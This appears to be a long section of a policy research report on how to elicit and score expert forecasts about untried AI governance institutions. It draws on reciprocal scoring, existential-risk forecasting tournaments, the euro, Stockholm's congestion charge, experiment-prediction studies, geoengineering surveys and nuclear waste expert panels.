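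The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes in the inspectorate will usually expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic would. That expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and has a reason to say it. In Prelec's model, if the group is large and its members share the same starting assumptions, experts get the best expected score by answering honestly, as long as the others do too.

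Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, cite a 2017 experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. That could help with panellists like the one in the Millennium Project's survey who gave a requirement a 10 to promote discussion of it. But the experts who said yes would earn their 0.47 points whether or not the inspectorate would detect the violation. The score encourages them to report what they believe, but it cannot correct a belief they all share.

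### Predicting another group's answer

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers recruit people who have forecast well in the past, divide them into two teams that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between that prediction and the actual median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

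Forecasters might also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they all choose the same number. They could win by all answering zero, or by all building careful models and answering 500 million. Answering zero won't work if everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, provided that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. That is plausible for some questions in epidemiology, but two careful people could study an AI inspectorate for months and still disagree about whether China would let its inspectors in.

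In the first of two studies, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be offered prizes for matching the real outcomes, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament), or prizes drawn by lot. The table gives their errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average.

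| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' estimates were about as accurate as people who predicted the outcomes. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group with prizes for matching outcomes did slightly better. The results are good evidence that reciprocal scoring encourages effort. But effort could bring these participants closer to the truth because they had links to past data on every question, and no such data exist for AI inspections.

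The second study came closer to rating an untried institution. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19, first assuming no sudden change of policy and then under 13 hypothetical policies or bundles. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83), although they had not communicated.

They were also too optimistic about the pandemic. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by late September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also about 280,000, a forecaster who correctly answered 379,000 would have lost prize money for it.

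The ranking of policies could still have been roughly right, because it depended on differences between forecasts. Later research found, as the forecasters had expected, that banning large gatherings did relatively little. It found weaker evidence for the effectiveness of stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy. However, Karger and colleagues caution that the real orders were often less strict than the hypothetical one.

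A shared error about the inspectorate would be harder to notice. Suppose both teams read the same hopeful reports and settle on an 80% chance of detection, but the true chance is 30%. A forecaster who works this out privately would be penalized (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25, for reporting 30% and nothing for reporting 80%. In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%.

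Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, so that unusual information is less likely to stay private. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. A large team can help find documents that exist, but it would not reveal how a future government will hide a computing centre.

### Breaking the question into nearer events

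Organisers can also ask experts about the steps that would have to come before detection. Governments have to adopt a treaty, the important countries have to join, someone has to pay for inspectors, and the inspectors have to reach the sites. Each step has a checkable outcome, so experts can build a track record on the same institution they are rating.

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that governments adopt the treaty by 2030. If they do, the expert sees a 40% chance that both the United States and China join, then a 60% chance of adequate funding, and then a 50% chance that inspectors can enter suspicious sites within a month. The chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3.6%. The first forecast can be scored whatever happens, but the second can be scored only if the treaty is adopted, which the expert considers 30% likely.

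The early steps also require different knowledge from the last one. A diplomat might forecast adoption and membership correctly without knowing how to recognise a disguised training run. Counting inspections has a further weakness, because an inspectorate could make a thousand visits to declared sites and never reach a hidden one.

Time is another difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock allow that better forecasting methods might bring only modest gains, limited to one to five years ahead, though they consider the methods well worth using even so. But governments could easily take five years to negotiate an inspectorate.

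### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

Forecasters can estimate the chance of detection if governments create the inspectorate and the chance if they don't, but it is a mistake to treat the difference as the inspectorate's effect. Karger and colleagues use masks to explain why. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives.

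With the inspectorate, the error could go the other way. In this invented example, international relations are equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. The last two columns give the chance that anyone, including a spy or a whistleblower, detects the violation within a year.

| Relations | Chance that governments create the inspectorate | Detection without it | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|
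| Cooperative | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Hostile | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The inspectorate adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection whether or not relations are cooperative. But if governments create it, relations are probably cooperative, so the chance of detection is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If they do not, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%. A perfectly calibrated expert would report a difference of 34 points, more than three times the inspectorate's real effect.

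Karger and colleagues avoid this by telling forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. For the inspectorate, forecasters would imagine it being created tomorrow, under today's international relations. Their answer then measures the right thing, but nobody can score it, because governments will not create an inspectorate tomorrow. If they create one years later, organisers will be able to score only the ordinary conditional forecast. Organisers therefore need to ask both questions and label them clearly.

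### What short-run accuracy showed about long-run views

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether forecasters' track record on near-term events could settle a disagreement about distant ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered questions about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and AI, some with outcomes that would be known within two years and others with outcomes as late as 2100.

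The two groups disagreed strongly about the long run. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the record so far gives little reason to trust either the high or the low estimates.

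This doesn't prove that short-run accuracy is irrelevant. The groups' scores were so close that the researchers had little difference in skill to work with, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four measures, but superforecasters were further off, giving what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Individually, the tournament's forecasters also failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

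The participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of every long-run risk. An organiser who weighted people by that skill would have reported lower risks than one who weighted them by accuracy on the 38 questions. Nobody will know for decades which report would have been closer to the truth. If the same happened with the inspectorate, the choice of substitute for a track record could decide the result.

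### Statements that people can score

Experts have already given some answers that include a date. The most relevant is the Demos Helsinki statement, from Ojanen and colleagues, that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade.

The panel rated its probability from 1 to 5, so anyone scoring the answers has to convert them into percentages. If the five points stand for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the panel's average is 48%. The squared penalty would be 0.27 if the instruments exist and 0.23 if they do not, so the outcome will show almost nothing about the panel as a whole. It will count in favour of some members and against others, but only on one question. Members may also dispute the result, since the study did not define "robust".

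The table includes other statements with dates. Ratings out of 5 are average probability ratings, where 5 means very likely.

| Statement | Answer | When people can score it |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Already true in July 2025 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 out of 5 | 2029 |
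| Robust global instruments exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 out of 5 | Around 2030 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | Superforecasters 1%, experts 9% | 2030 |
| AI causes a catastrophe within five years under business as usual (Saeri and colleagues) | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Late 2030 |
| AI develops too fast over ten years for governments to keep up | 4.18 out of 5 | 2034 |

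The question about Bostrom is one of the easiest to score because it names the person who will decide. The forecasts of catastrophe have numerical thresholds but apply only under business as usual. The terms "powerful" and "keep up" are more open to dispute. The table omits the Millennium Project's effectiveness ratings because they have neither a date nor a measurable result.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

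Two UN bodies that were only proposals when the Demos Helsinki panel answered now exist. In September 2024 countries agreed to create an independent scientific panel on AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* dates its first meeting to 3 March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN panel.

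The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva five days later. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described it as a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. By November, new co-chairs were planning a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to use the panel's work as a guide.

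Anyone who predicted in mid-2024 that the UN would have a working scientific panel on AI by the end of 2026 was right, but that is little evidence that the same person could judge how useful such a panel would be. The panel's design was not yet settled, so it was unclear what they were rating. In May 2025, with negotiations still under way, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested letting a council of 40 member states revise the wording of the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority. An expert who valued scientific independence might have rated that version much lower than one in which the scientists decided the final wording.

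The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the panel's success will depend on balancing scientific credibility with political legitimacy. A published report is evidence that the panel can work, but its purpose is to help governments make better decisions. To judge whether it does, researchers would have to find decisions that governments changed after the report and ask whether they would have made the same changes without it. A law that cites the panel would not be enough to show this, because governments already had other scientific advice on AI.

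The panel and the Dialogue do not settle whether the instruments in the Demos Helsinki statement will exist by 2030. A generous judge might count the two bodies as a start, while a strict one would wait for a treaty with enforcement powers. Neither body inspects anyone, so even years of experience with both would produce no detected or missed violations to compare with an expert's forecast.

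## How advance judgements fared when the institution or policy was later tried

The UN's AI bodies are too new for anyone to check advance judgements of them, but researchers can compare earlier judgements of some older institutions and policies with what happened. US economists argued throughout the 1990s about whether Europe should share a currency, and many European countries now use the euro. Pollsters asked Stockholm's residents about a congestion charge before the city tried one. Researchers have also asked experts to predict the results of experiments. These predictions provide the best quantitative evidence, but the experiments are the least like an international agency.

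### What US economists expected of the euro

*The euro* (Jonung and Drea, 2008) reviewed about 190 publications by US economists on European monetary union, dating from 1989, when an official report recommended the union, to 2002, when euro notes and coins appeared. Academics wrote more than 140 of them and Federal Reserve economists about 50. This was published opinion rather than structured elicitation. Nobody had asked the economists the same question or given them a common scale, and a few frequent contributors dominated the debate.

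One of them, Rudiger Dornbusch, summed up the critics' positions as "It can't happen", "It's a bad idea" and "It can't last".

Economists who thought European monetary union would not happen were wrong. In 1992 Martin Feldstein considered it highly improbable that Europe would begin the 21st century with a successful monetary union, but eleven countries permanently fixed their exchange rates in January 1999. Some narrower forecasts did better. In 1995 Patricia Pollard of the Federal Reserve correctly ruled out a start in 1997 and expected a delay of at least two years. She also doubted that the union would be fully operational before the end of the decade, which was correct if a currency without notes and coins does not count as fully operational.

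Most academics were more interested in whether the union was wise, which they judged using the theory of optimum currency areas. Countries that share a currency save on exchange costs, but none can devalue or cut interest rates when its own economy slumps. This matters less if workers can move to where the jobs are, or if a central budget supports regions in trouble. One study estimated that when income in a US region fell by a dollar, the region paid 34 cents less in federal tax and received 6 cents more in transfers, which together offset 40% of the loss. Europe had no comparable budget and its workers moved less, so many academics thought it poorly suited to a single currency.

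In December 2008 Jonung and Drea wrote that US economists' pessimistic forecasts about the euro had not come true. They blamed the underlying theory, which compared a shared currency with floating exchange rates, when Europe's real alternative was a system of fixed but adjustable rates that had led to repeated devaluations and tension between governments. Jonung worked for the European Commission, which had an interest in the euro's success, but some of the US economists had made the same criticism.

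### What the debt crisis changed

A year later Greece was in a financial crisis, which spread to Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus. *Ten years after the start of the euro crisis* (Banerjee, Kouretas and colleagues, 2021) describes what the crisis revealed about the currency's design. Some of the critics' worries proved justified. The euro area had no shared budget to cushion these countries, and they could not devalue, so they had to hold down wages and prices instead. A country that needs to become 20% cheaper than its partners can do so in about five years if its own prices don't change and theirs rise by 4% a year. If theirs rise by 1%, roughly the euro area's average between 2010 and 2020, it takes about twenty years.

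The crisis also weakened one of the optimists' main arguments. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose had argued that a shared currency would increase trade and make the members' economies move more closely together. Banerjee and colleagues report that industry instead became more concentrated in northern Europe, which probably made the economies less alike.

The biggest surprise came from the banks, which held large amounts of their own governments' debt. A weak government therefore endangered its banks, and failing banks added to the government's debts. Almost no one foresaw the need for a banking union, in which the members supervise banks together. Banerjee and colleagues write that no one did, but Jonung and Drea's review includes a 1992 proposal by Barry Eichengreen to loosen the limits on the European Central Bank's role in financial supervision, and a 1998 warning by Charles Calomiris about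 weak banks in Italy and Spain. An average rating of the euro would have hidden both the proposal and the warning.

Economists still disagree about whether the euro was a mistake. At a 2016 conference described in a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post, Paul Krugman argued that the euro area had never been an optimum currency area, while the journalist Martin Sandbu blamed bad policy choices rather than the currency. A later reappraisal, also called *It Can’t Happen, It’s a Bad Idea, It Won’t Last*, sides with the US critics and calls Jonung and Drea's defence untimely. More data may not settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe the same countries over the same years without the euro.

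Those who expected the euro to collapse have been wrong so far. Bulgaria became the 21st member on 1 January 2026 (European Commission, *Bulgaria Joins the Euro*, 2026), and no country had left. But the European Central Bank intervened during the crisis and governments then created a banking union, so the euro that survived differs somewhat from the one the critics judged. Someone who said in 1998 that the original design would fail could reasonably claim to have been half right.

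How accurate the critics appear therefore depends on the date and the question. A scorer would have rated them poorly in 2008 and well in 2012. An AI agency could look just as successful for its first ten years, until a crisis tested it.

The euro also shows why agreement among experts can be weak evidence. Many of the academics relied on the same theory, so a larger panel of them would have missed the same things. Bayoumi and Eichengreen recall in *Aftershocks of Monetary Unification* that in the early 1990s economists widely agreed that the United States was not an optimum currency area either. The dollar had survived anyway, so failing the theory's test could not show that a currency would break up. Federal Reserve economists, who wrote more about how the new central bank would operate, were generally more positive than the academics, so here too a panel's judgement would have depended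 on who was on it.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday. The trial ended in July, residents voted on the charge in September, and it returned permanently in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson 2014) brings together the polls and the traffic counts.

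| Date | Support, excluding "don't know" or blank votes | Traffic across the boundary, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% | No charge yet |
| Just before the trial | 34% | No charge yet |
| 2006 trial and referendum | 53% | −21.0% during the trial |
| December 2007 | 65% | −18.7% from August 2007 |
| Late 2013 | 72% | −22.1% |

After the first few weeks of the trial, traffic settled at about 22% below the same months of 2005, a larger reduction than the 10–15% the city had aimed for. On the main roads into and out of the centre, delays fell by a third in the morning rush hour and by half in the afternoon. Traffic returned to almost its old level when the trial ended and fell again when the charge came back, which is good evidence that the charge caused the reduction. The city had also added bus services, but Eliasson attributes almost none of the effect to them.

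Support for the charge fell from 43% to 34% as the trial approached. Eliasson says this is common, because a detailed proposal makes the disadvantages of a charge easier to see. Schuett and colleagues suspected that detail would also reduce support for their safety practices.

Eliasson offers several explanations for the later rise in support. The benefits were larger and the inconvenience smaller than most people had expected. People may also have got used to paying for road space, or stopped opposing something they could no longer prevent. The referendum gave the charge democratic legitimacy, and the government then promised the revenue to a new road, which reassured drivers that the charge was not an attack on them.

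Before the trial, some opponents were probably forecasting as well as stating a preference, since a major reason people resist congestion charges is that they believe the charges will not work. That forecast was wrong in Stockholm. But support changed in the same way among people who believed in the charge's effects and people who did not, and even among people without a car. Among car owners who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%. Better information about traffic therefore can't explain the whole change.

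People also forgot how their opinions had changed. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When pollsters asked in 2007 about the same period, only 13% said so. Researchers who want to compare opinions before and after an AI agency opens will need to record people's opinions before it opens, because they cannot reliably reconstruct them later.

The 34% approval rating was thus a poor guide to how well the charge would work and how popular it would become. If the city had held its referendum just before the trial, the charge would probably have lost. Early approval ratings could be similarly misleading for an unpopular proposal for an AI agency. However, it would be a mistake to add 20 or 30 points to every approval rating on the assumption that familiarity will help. People in Stockholm could see the charge's benefit on their way to work, but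 an AI inspectorate's main benefit would be preventing accidents, which is harder to see.

Support can also fall again. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports a slight decline in Stockholm and Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge in 2013, after the cities revised their systems. The result also depends on who votes. The 53% was for the city of Stockholm only. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and the combined vote was against the charge, although most of those municipalities already had a majority of opponents.

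Support for the euro has followed a similar pattern. The European Central Bank (2025) noted that support in Bulgaria was fairly low before it adopted the euro because people feared price rises. The same had happened before earlier changeovers, and support typically rose afterwards.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The euro and the Stockholm charge are single cases, so they cannot show how often advance judgements are right, but experiments with many treatments can. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to predict the results of 15 versions of a simple task. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The versions differed mainly in one paragraph of the instructions, which might offer a payment, a donation to charity or a comparison with other participants.

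DellaVigna and Pope contacted 314 experts, mainly economists and psychologists, and 208 gave complete forecasts. Before forecasting, the experts saw results from three other versions of the experiment, which showed them roughly what people scored and how much pay affected their scores.

| Forecast | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| One expert | 169 |
| Average of 5 experts | 114 |
| Average of 20 experts | 99 |
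| Average of all 208 | 94 |

The average of the 208 experts' forecasts was off by about 5% of the typical score and was more accurate than 96% of the experts. Averaging just a few experts' forecasts achieved most of this gain. This is encouraging for anyone who uses a panel, but averaging does not remove errors that the experts share. For a version with very low pay, for example, the average forecast was off by more than 200 points.

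Professors with more citations were no more accurate than others, and neither were people who had published on a treatment's topic. Tetlock's political experts had also been no more accurate within their own specialities than outside them.

### Ranking options and predicting the size of effects

DellaVigna and Pope also asked students and online workers the same questions. The experts predicted the scores more accurately, but the other groups ranked the versions just as well. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.83 for the experts' average forecast and 0.95 for the online workers'. Many of the online workers guessed too low for every version, which made their errors large but didn't change how they ranked the versions.

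An invented example shows why this matters for institutions. Two experts predict what share of violations three possible AI inspectorates would detect.

| Inspectorate | True share detected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak powers | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate powers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Strong powers | 30% | 80% | 18% |

A ranks the inspectorates correctly but is wrong by 40 percentage points on average, while B ranks them in reverse order but is wrong by only 8. A would be more useful to a government that had already decided to create an inspectorate, and B to one deciding whether any of the three was worth the money. The Millennium Project's survey reported both a ranking and a level of approval, and the ranking could be sound even if "high" effectiveness was far too optimistic.

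But ranking is not always the easier task. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, tested 53 ways to encourage gym members to exercise more during a four-week programme. This was a megastudy, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same outcome. About 45% of the treatments significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best one offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout. Forecasters, including 90 practitioners, failed to predict which treatments would work best.

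The gym forecasters may have had a harder job because many of their options were variations on similar ideas, while the key-pressing experiment included large differences in pay. If so, experts might be able to judge whether a treaty would work better with inspectors than without, but not rank five agencies that differ only in their committees.

Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic about how much an intervention will achieve. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast predicted quite well which effects would be larger. Forecasters who were more confident were less accurate.

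*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same optimism, along with the result in its title. One simple rule researchers can use as a benchmark is to predict that an intervention will have no effect. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters also expected too much from interventions that turned out to have no effect, and they hardly changed their minds when they learned of a pilot's disappointing results. Those who called themselves experts on the subject were especially resistant to changing theirs.

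These findings are a reason to discount high effectiveness ratings for AI bodies, but they don't show by how much. US academics had the opposite bias about the euro. People who design or study interventions may expect them to work, while economists judging someone else's currency look for faults. A panel rating AI bodies could include both kinds of people.

### How similar these cases are to an AI agency

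| Case | Scale | Precedent | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | Eleven countries at first | Older currency unions, including the dollar | About ten years before the first severe test |
| Stockholm charge | One city | Singapore and London | Traffic fell on the first day |
| Key-pressing experiment | Ten minutes of each person's time | Three results from the same experiment | Within months |
| AI inspectorate | Ideally every country that can train powerful models | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates | Possibly none if a violation stays secret |

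The euro is the closest match to an AI treaty. It required governments to give up a power they valued, its rules came from a treaty, and it had no exact precedent. But the eleven founding countries already belonged to the European Union, with its own courts and budget, and none of them could gain a military advantage by secretly keeping its old currency, as a country might by breaking an AI treaty. Economists could also observe inflation and unemployment every month, whereas an inspectorate could go for years without knowing what it had missed.

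The Stockholm trial is useful mainly as a warning about approval ratings taken before a policy is tried. A city can introduce a congestion charge for seven months, measure the traffic and then remove the charge. Governments could not easily test a ban on large training runs in the same way, because a company might wait for the trial to end.

The experiments offer the strongest evidence about forecasting but concern the smallest changes. The experts predicted how thousands of people would respond to a paragraph of text, so differences between individuals largely cancelled out. An international agency might depend on the decisions of two or three governments, whose differences would not cancel out. The experts had also seen three results before they started, which served a similar purpose to seed questions. A panel assessing an AI agency could not be given comparable results from three earlier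 agencies.

### What never gets built

All of these cases share a selection problem, because researchers can score judgements only about things that somebody tried. Edinburgh residents clearly rejected a congestion charge in a vote without first trying it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment. Because the charge was never introduced, there are no traffic figures to show whether its opponents were as mistaken about traffic as Stockholm's were.

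Governments choose which institutions to try, and their choices can make experts look better or worse than they are. Suppose a panel doubts all of 100 proposed institutions, and 40 of them would in fact work. Governments create 20, mostly ones with willing members and enough money, and 15 succeed. The panel appears to have been wrong three times out of four, although it was right about 60 of the 100. If governments instead preferred weak agencies that threatened nobody, a panel that expected new agencies to work would look too optimistic, even if it was right about the strong ones that governments turned down.

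Small pilots would let organisers score some forecasts sooner. A few countries could let foreign inspectors into their data centres for a year, and a panel could predict how many hidden test jobs the inspectors would find. But the countries that volunteered would probably be those with the least to hide. Gelman (2015), in *The connection between varying treatment effects…*, discusses a similar problem in randomised trials, where Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the sites that chose to take part differed from others in ways related to the measured effect.

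## How experts are consulted on solar geoengineering and long-lived nuclear waste

Researchers have consulted experts on solar geoengineering and long-lived nuclear waste because governments cannot pilot policies in either field. Cooling the planet for a year to see how other countries react would already be deployment, and testing whether people leave a nuclear waste store alone would take thousands of years.

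Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It may be cheap enough for one country to do alone, and no international body governs its deployment. *Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta, 2025) describes a fragmented set of institutions that cover some of its effects, which qualifies the common claim that it is unregulated.

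### Support for geoengineering

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*, analysed the answers of 723 climate negotiators and scientists. The respondents came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). The questionnaire asked how important it was to include geoengineering in climate negotiations and how much more should be invested in research on it. It also asked whether respondents would favour large-scale deployment in an emergency in which it was too late to avoid a catastrophe by conventional means.

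| Share in favour, excluding "I don't know" | Negotiators | IPCC contributors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include it in negotiations | 50% | 31% | 45% |
| Invest more in research | 64% | 31% | 53% |
| Deploy it in an emergency | 68% | 52% | 64% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger counted a "moderate" answer as support for research and deployment but not for negotiations. About one in five respondents answered "don't know" to the deployment question or skipped it. If they are counted as not in favour, support for deployment falls from 64% to about 51%.

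Asking about an emergency probably raised support too. When New Scientist later surveyed 120 IPCC contributors (Centre for Climate Repair, *IPCC opinions on solar geoengineering*), only 21% agreed that the world should consider deployment if emissions made it certain to pass 2°C of warming (full results in SRM360's *Experts weigh in on SRM*). In the earlier survey, 52% of IPCC contributors favoured deployment in an emergency, although the two surveys reached different people in different years.

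Support was lower still in interviews. For *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering*, Kravitz, Yoder and colleagues (2026) interviewed 63 climate experts in the United States and India in 2021. Only 3% supported deployment and 35% opposed it, while most did neither.

### Expected damage in the world and at home

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also asked respondents how climate change would affect living conditions up to 2100, first in the world and then in their home country. For each question, the table shows how much more or less likely respondents were to support geoengineering if they expected "very negative" effects, after controlling for age, training, their answer to the other question and several other factors.

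| Expected "very negative" effects | Include in negotiations | More research | Emergency deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the world | −16 points | −19 points | −9 points |
| In the home country | +11 points | +25 points | +11 points |

In Springer Nature Research Communities' *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recalls that the result in the first row surprised the researchers. They had expected the most worried experts to be the most willing to intervene, but found this only among experts worried about their own countries. Someone who fears for the whole planet may distrust another global intervention, while a negotiator whose own country faces ruin may accept the risk. The survey did not test these explanations.

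Income partly explained the home-country effect, since people from poorer countries were more supportive of negotiations and research. After the researchers allowed for income, only the effect on research (18 points) was clearly larger than chance would explain. Economic projections gave a similar result to people's beliefs. If a country's projected loss of income by 2100 was 50 percentage points larger, its experts were about 18 points more likely to want more research, or 12 points after allowing for current income.

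None of the surveys about AI institutions included a published analysis like this. An expert from a country with no AI companies might welcome an AI agency because it would restrain foreign companies, while an expert from California might oppose it because it would restrain local ones, even if they agreed about how well it would work. Organisers could look for such patterns by asking each expert how much harm they expect from AI, both worldwide and in their own country.

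### Whether governments could manage it

These questions were mostly about geoengineering itself, but Cherry and colleagues (2024), in *The strategic and governance implications of solar radiation modification*, asked about its governance. They sent their survey to delegates from the UN climate conferences in Glasgow and Sharm el-Sheikh. The 871 people who responded were 4.4% of those whose invitations did not bounce.

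Fewer than 20% of the delegates thought it likely that the global community would create an effective system for managing particle spraying. The figure was only 11% among delegates from the Global North, compared with 34% among those from the Global South. Cherry and colleagues suggest that delegates from the South are generally more favourable to the technology because their countries expect to suffer more from climate change. Some of their optimism may be hope, since having more reason to want a working system doesn't make one more likely.

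The researchers left the meaning of "effective" to the respondents, so a delegate could have meant a system that stops rogue countries or one that shares decisions fairly. Their questions about conflict were more concrete. If one country started building the capacity to spray particles, 80% expected at least one other country to develop a similar programme, 53% expected countermeasures and 12% expected military action. If the country announced it would start spraying immediately, about 26% expected military action. People could recognise most of these events if they happened, but only after some country had acted.

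Although delegates were pessimistic about governance, half of the official country representatives favoured including the technology in UN negotiations. In the New Scientist survey, 81% said that the world needed a new treaty or convention to govern deployment. The Demos Helsinki panel similarly rated global AI governance as highly desirable but not very probable.

### Sixteen experts and 10,000 years

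The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository for waste from US nuclear weapons work, 655 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Its planners had to estimate the risk that people would break into it by accident over the next 10,000 years, for example while drilling for gas. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories consulted experts about this risk in 1990.

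Sandia sent out 71 requests and received 126 nominations. Three professors then chose 16 of the 70 nominees who expressed interest, looking for a mix of disciplines and no personal stake in the findings. Stephen Hora, one of the three, later questioned the experts and wrote up the results. The experts worked in four teams of four, which Hora and his colleagues named Boston, Southwest, Washington A and Washington B.

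The experts toured the site and practised expressing their beliefs as probabilities. Sandia asked each of them to spend about two weeks preparing an analysis, whereas Schuett's respondents spent about 15 seconds on each AI safety practice. At a second meeting, specialists in decision analysis helped each team break its question into parts and quantify them.

The Southwest team first estimated a 0.1% chance that the United States would keep political control of the area for 10,000 years. It then considered three ways technology might develop and estimated the chance of an intrusion in each. The table gives the team's averages for the case in which US control ends.

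| Technological knowledge | Chance of this future | Chance of intrusion in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 47.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Declines steadily | 8.75% | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Falls and recovers | 43.75% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| Total | | | 8.0% |

Three-quarters of the risk comes from the future in which people forget the waste while their civilisation is in decline, then relearn how to drill. A society that kept advancing would probably detect the waste before drilling into it, and one that kept declining would lose the means to reach it. These differences would not have appeared in a single rating of the repository's safety.

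Each member also gave a range for the overall risk, from a value they thought almost certainly too low to one they thought almost certainly too high. One member's best estimate was 4%, with a range from 0.1% to 40%, and another's was 20%, with a range from 1% to 80%. The Millennium Project's participants could not express uncertainty this wide on the scale they were given.

Breaking up the question can also expose a hidden assumption. One member of the Washington A team first guessed a 7% risk of intrusion, but this member's answers to the separate questions implied 70%. The member had first assumed that guards might protect the site for a long time, but assumed no guards when answering the separate questions. The 7% figure alone would not have shown how much the estimate depended on guards.

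### Splitting an AI question in the same way

The same method would help with the supervised computing centres. Suppose two experts both say the centres have a 50% chance of preventing a secret training run, but for different reasons.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that chip-making stays in a few countries | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the centres work if it does | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the centres work if it spreads | 10% | 10% |
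| Overall chance | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary survey would record perfect agreement, but the separate answers show that A worries more about how the centres would operate and B more about where chips will come from. A study of chip factories might change B's estimate considerably, while A would be more interested in a trial of the inspections.

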